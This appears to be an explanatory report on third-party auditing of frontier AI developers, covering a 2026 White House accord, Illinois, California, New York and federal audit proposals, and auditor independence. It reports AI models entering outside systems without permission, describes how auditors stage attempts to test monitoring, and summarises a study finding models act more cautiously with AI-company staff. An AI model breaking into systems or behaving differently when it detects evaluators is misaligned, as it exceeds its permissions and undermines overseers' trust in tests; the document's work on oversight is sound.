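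Much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason. The full results of testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one, and a description of how a company guards its model's weights would help someone trying to steal them.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outsider can examine what a model does or whether the company behind it keeps its commitments. People call both kinds of examination audits, but each kind requires different evidence.

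| | Testing a model | Auditing a company |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | Does the company do what it promised? |
| Evidence | The model's answers and actions | Records, interviews, samples of logs, staged incidents |
| Invented example of a finding | The model broke into 3 of 10 practice networks | The company released a model before its safety committee had approved it |
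| When the finding goes out of date | When the developer changes the model | When the company changes its staff, rules or procedures |
| What it can miss | Whether anyone at the company acts on the result | Dangers the company never promised to control |

An executive order that Trump signed in 2026 concerns the first column. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order gives the government 30 days to review powerful models, down from 90 in an earlier draft that the industry resisted. In that time, officials could learn that a model is good at hacking, but not necessarily whether its developer follows its own rules about who may use the model.

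A company can follow its safety framework fully and still release a dangerous model if the framework sets the risk threshold too high. It can also skip every test it promised and release a model that happens to be harmless.

### How an auditor could check one promise

In September 2026 six companies promised to keep their models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in ways nobody intended. If this meant that the models never do so, it would already be false. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Finding one more case would add little, so it would be more useful for an auditor to check whether the companies' monitoring notices such attempts.

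Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring does. An auditor could take the claim through the five steps like this:

1. **Hypothesis.** The auditor puts a number on the claim: the monitoring flags at least 95% of attempts to reach outside systems. Because a missed attempt could be very harmful and the company holds the evidence, the auditor presumes that the true figure is lower until the data show otherwise.
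2. **Test design.** The auditor writes 59 staged attempts that use a range of methods. One or two executives know about them, but the staff who watch the alerts do not.
3. **Data collection.** Over several weeks the auditor slips the attempts in among ordinary work and records which ones set off an alert, and how quickly someone responded.
4. **Analysis.** If the monitoring caught only 95% of attempts, it would catch all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. That is within the usual 5% tolerance, so a perfect score supports the claim and a single miss does not. An auditor who wants to allow for one miss needs 93 attempts.
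5. **Public report.** The auditor publishes the score and the general kinds of attempt, but keeps the working details of any method that got through until the company has fixed the gap.

Stronger claims require an impractical number of staged attempts. To support a claim of a 99.9% detection rate, the monitoring would have to catch 2,995 in a row. Staged attempts also test the monitoring only against methods that somebody has already thought of.

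The auditor can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of runs that the monitoring did *not* flag. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attempts, the true rate among unflagged runs is probably below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000, a common approximation for the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In a million unflagged runs, there could still be as many as 1,000 missed attempts at that rate.

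### The White House accord

The promise about hacking comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

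The text runs to two pages. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
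- The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

This closely resembles the arrangement in banks. It is also a firmer promise than many developers made two years earlier at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), where they committed to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate".

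The accord mainly covers company audits, since the outside auditor's job is to check the controls. None of its four layers gives the auditor a right to publish. The report goes to the board, which must make sure the company fixes the problems. That may work well, but customers and other researchers would have no way to tell. The Belfer Center could find no specific public response to most of the serious findings it examined.

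The accord gave no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
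| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

(Musk's company appears in the December statement as SpaceX.)

The auditors have no deadline to finish anything. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor who starts in early January may have only a roadmap to audit against. Starting early has an advantage, because the auditor could point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard will later judge a company against the auditor's own work.

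The auditor's job description has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will now hire one "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that means continuous monitoring of the models, which would need far more staff and access than a yearly review of procedures, but the wording may just be imprecise. The contracts will show which is meant, though people outside the companies may not be able to read them.

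A company that misses a date faces no legal consequences. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted in the text, though, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

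### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party. California and New York had already passed similar transparency laws, but those did not require the audit.

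The audit applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material departures from the law, and recommend improvements where appropriate. Auditors need suitable expertise and must be free of certain conflicts of interest.

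The Act also requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company's own promises therefore become legal duties, and the auditor can report a breach of them as a breach of the law. This is a clever way to regulate a field without agreed standards. However, it also rewards vague promises, because an auditor can more easily show that a company missed a specific test due by a specific date than that it failed to carry out "appropriate evaluations". The Act limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it handles models that get around oversight.

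Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. State officials can therefore check whether the redactions hide anything the public should know, a role nobody has under the White House accord.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2028. Before the signing, The X Radio reported that lawmakers had moved the date back from 2027 and had amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which go up to $3 million per violation. That maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. It is trivial for the largest developers, who probably care more about the prospect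 of a published finding.

### California, Virginia and New York

California has instead regulated auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two bills passed in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency brings together working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The sponsors had amended the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

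A register would let buyers see who does audits, and let the state remove firms that sell easy approval. But what the ban covers would depend on how the law defines an audit. If the definition included unpaid work by academics and journalists, the ban would apply to the people who found most of the faults in this field.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a legislative commission to consider whether the state should have a framework for IVOs. If the commission favours one, it must also examine licensing. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on several of these bills, describes the study's purpose more firmly, as recommending legislation to license IVOs.

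A bill in the New York State Legislature would go further than any of these on independence. A state office would accredit verifiers and set the level of access that developers must give them. It could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier. This would give auditors less reason to go easy on a company they hope to work for, a problem that rules on fees do not address.

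### The federal draft

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Section 112 would require large frontier developers to hire an IVO to confirm that they comply. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that IVOs would receive liability protection.

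Accounts differ on who would license the IVOs. The IAPP calls them "state-licensed", but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal system run by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models. DLA Piper's version seems more likely to be right because it goes through the draft section by section.

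Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The draft would also override state laws for three years, which could suspend the Illinois audit around the time it was due to start. A developer would then face one set of auditors instead of several. The public would benefit only if the federal audit were at least as demanding as the state audits it replaced and actually began. Congress had not passed the draft by early December.

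### Who would write the standards

Auditors need standards to audit against in all of these schemes. Illinois refers them to "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed those for other purposes. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the 2023 one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary.

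Under the industry accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, so they would in effect set the standards for their own audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes other proposals, which would create a single independent or semi-independent organisation to test models.

Developers know more than anyone about how their models fail, and they can revise a standard within weeks of a new discovery. They also have an interest in standards that all six of them already meet. California's working groups, convened by a state agency, guard against that better but will probably be slower. A possible compromise would have companies draft the technical tests and someone else set the pass mark, because that is where the companies' interests are most likely to conflict with the public's.

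In the meantime, private certificates are appearing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the company AIUC recently announced a service for AI agents. It combines an established type of report on a firm's data controls with technical tests that the auditors repeat every quarter.

### A published test of frontier models

In August 2026 Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, published a test that matters to anyone who audits a frontier model. Its researchers asked whether models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes the work, which fits the five steps as follows:

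| Step | In Transluce's test |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and standard | Models change their behaviour with the user. The expectation at stake is that a test shows how a model treats everyone |
| Test design | Present the model with different identities and keep the underlying task the same |
| Data collection | Record the model's answers and its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering |
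| Analysis | Differences were small on average, but with employees of AI companies the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical |
| Public report and next question | Older models' traces sometimes revealed that the model had recognised the user. Newer models' traces no longer do, so researchers need another way to find out |

The design is the same as in the résumé experiments, and it needs no company records. An outsider with black-box access can compare the answers, and needs to see the traces only to investigate why the answers differ.

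If a model is more careful with people who work at AI companies, tests by those people will make it look slightly safer than it is for everyone else. Auditors who work inside a company, on its accounts and computers, could have the same problem. They can check by running a random share of their tests as an ordinary customer and comparing the results. The average effect Transluce found was small, which is not alarming in itself, and Transluce did not show that models hide dangerous abilities from their developers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem in newer models.

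Transluce's test examines models and does not measure whether a company keeps its commitments. Outsiders who want to assess that depend on information the company agrees to share, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report.

### Can auditors keep up?

Annual audits suit financial accounts, which cover a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. About three would therefore appear between Illinois's annual audits, and one or two between the twice-yearly audits in the federal draft. A certificate that requires new tests every quarter more closely matches the pace of releases.

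This objection applies strongly to relying on occasional tests of models, but less to audits of governance, which stay valid longer. An auditor can also examine a company's process once and then check that the company followed it for each new model.

The quality of the tests is a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and notes that people disagree about which risks matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors must find ways to observe a model without being detected. Steinhardt doubts that sampling real conversations is enough, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, because sampling measures how often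 a known failure happens, while stress tests look for failures that have not happened yet.

There may also be too few people to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. To audit a whole company, auditors would have to compete for a small pool of specialists with the developers, who can pay very well. A narrower job, such as testing whether a monitoring system raises an alert, doesn't seem to need such a full team.

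Chiodo is more persuasive about access. He says that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This is true of most organisations. For example, an engineer can explain in ten minutes which of four dashboards the staff actually look at.

### Who counts as independent

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a *Fortune* commentary that discloses this interest, criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls.

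Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These rules would bring business to firms like Schellman and might shut out academics and small nonprofits. The criticism is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the two pages. Desai also mentions that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system, a risk some auditors might prefer to leave out.

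Under both the accord and the Illinois law, the company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. That reform included assigning auditors at random, which would be difficult with only a handful of qualified auditors and six clients. A regulator could still choose the auditor from a short list or have a second team repeat part of the work.

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify that the companies are slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo expects such evaluators to befriend staff at Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural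 capture".

Evaluators who work closely with a developer can lose their independence, but outsiders who visit only twice a year see what the company has prepared for them. To protect their independence, evaluators could rotate every few months and report to an employer that takes no money from the developer. New York's proposed ban on moving straight to a job at a developer would also help.

Anthropic would also keep the right to redact information that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei rules out redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose from the start, and Edwards expects the choices about what to redact to be political and commercial. Publishing some material, such as the details of an unfixed security hole, would be reckless. The exemption for proprietary information is the worrying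 one, because a company can call almost anything about how it works proprietary. A company would find it much harder to use that exemption to hide bad news if it had to mark each redaction and show a regulator the full text.

### Whom the audits protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law, whose narrow scope seems to have kept it from changing employers' behaviour much. For frontier AI companies, the protection could be legal. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by Fathom, a nonprofit, for voluntary schemes that would give companies some immunity from lawsuits over harm if they prove they follow safety standards.

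Fathom says it developed the idea of the IVO. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom staff member argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that independent verifiers would build up the science that serious oversight needs. The first claim is hard to dispute. Immunity gives companies a reason to volunteer. Without a reward, a voluntary scheme might attract only companies with nothing to hide.

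But immunity also gives companies more reason to look for the verifier most likely to pass them. If a verifier passed a company by mistake, the people harmed could no longer sue. Lawmakers could offer a smaller reward, for example by protecting a company only over faults that the audit disclosed and the company then fixed on time.

The federal draft would shield auditors from lawsuits. Some protection makes sense, because an auditor who fears being sued by a developer may soften a report. However, the Transparency Coalition bases its case for AI auditors on the consequences that bad auditors face in accountancy, citing Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books and collapsed. If the shield also covered careless approvals, auditors would have less reason to be careful. It could instead protect them from developers who dislike a finding, but leave them liable to people harmed by their negligence.

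The law firm Cooley, which sells companies advice on compulsory audits, warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. This advice is ordinary, but it could lead companies to route their most candid safety assessments through lawyers, where auditors may not be able to see them. Lawmakers can prevent this by listing the records that a developer must always show its auditor, starting with test results and incident reports.
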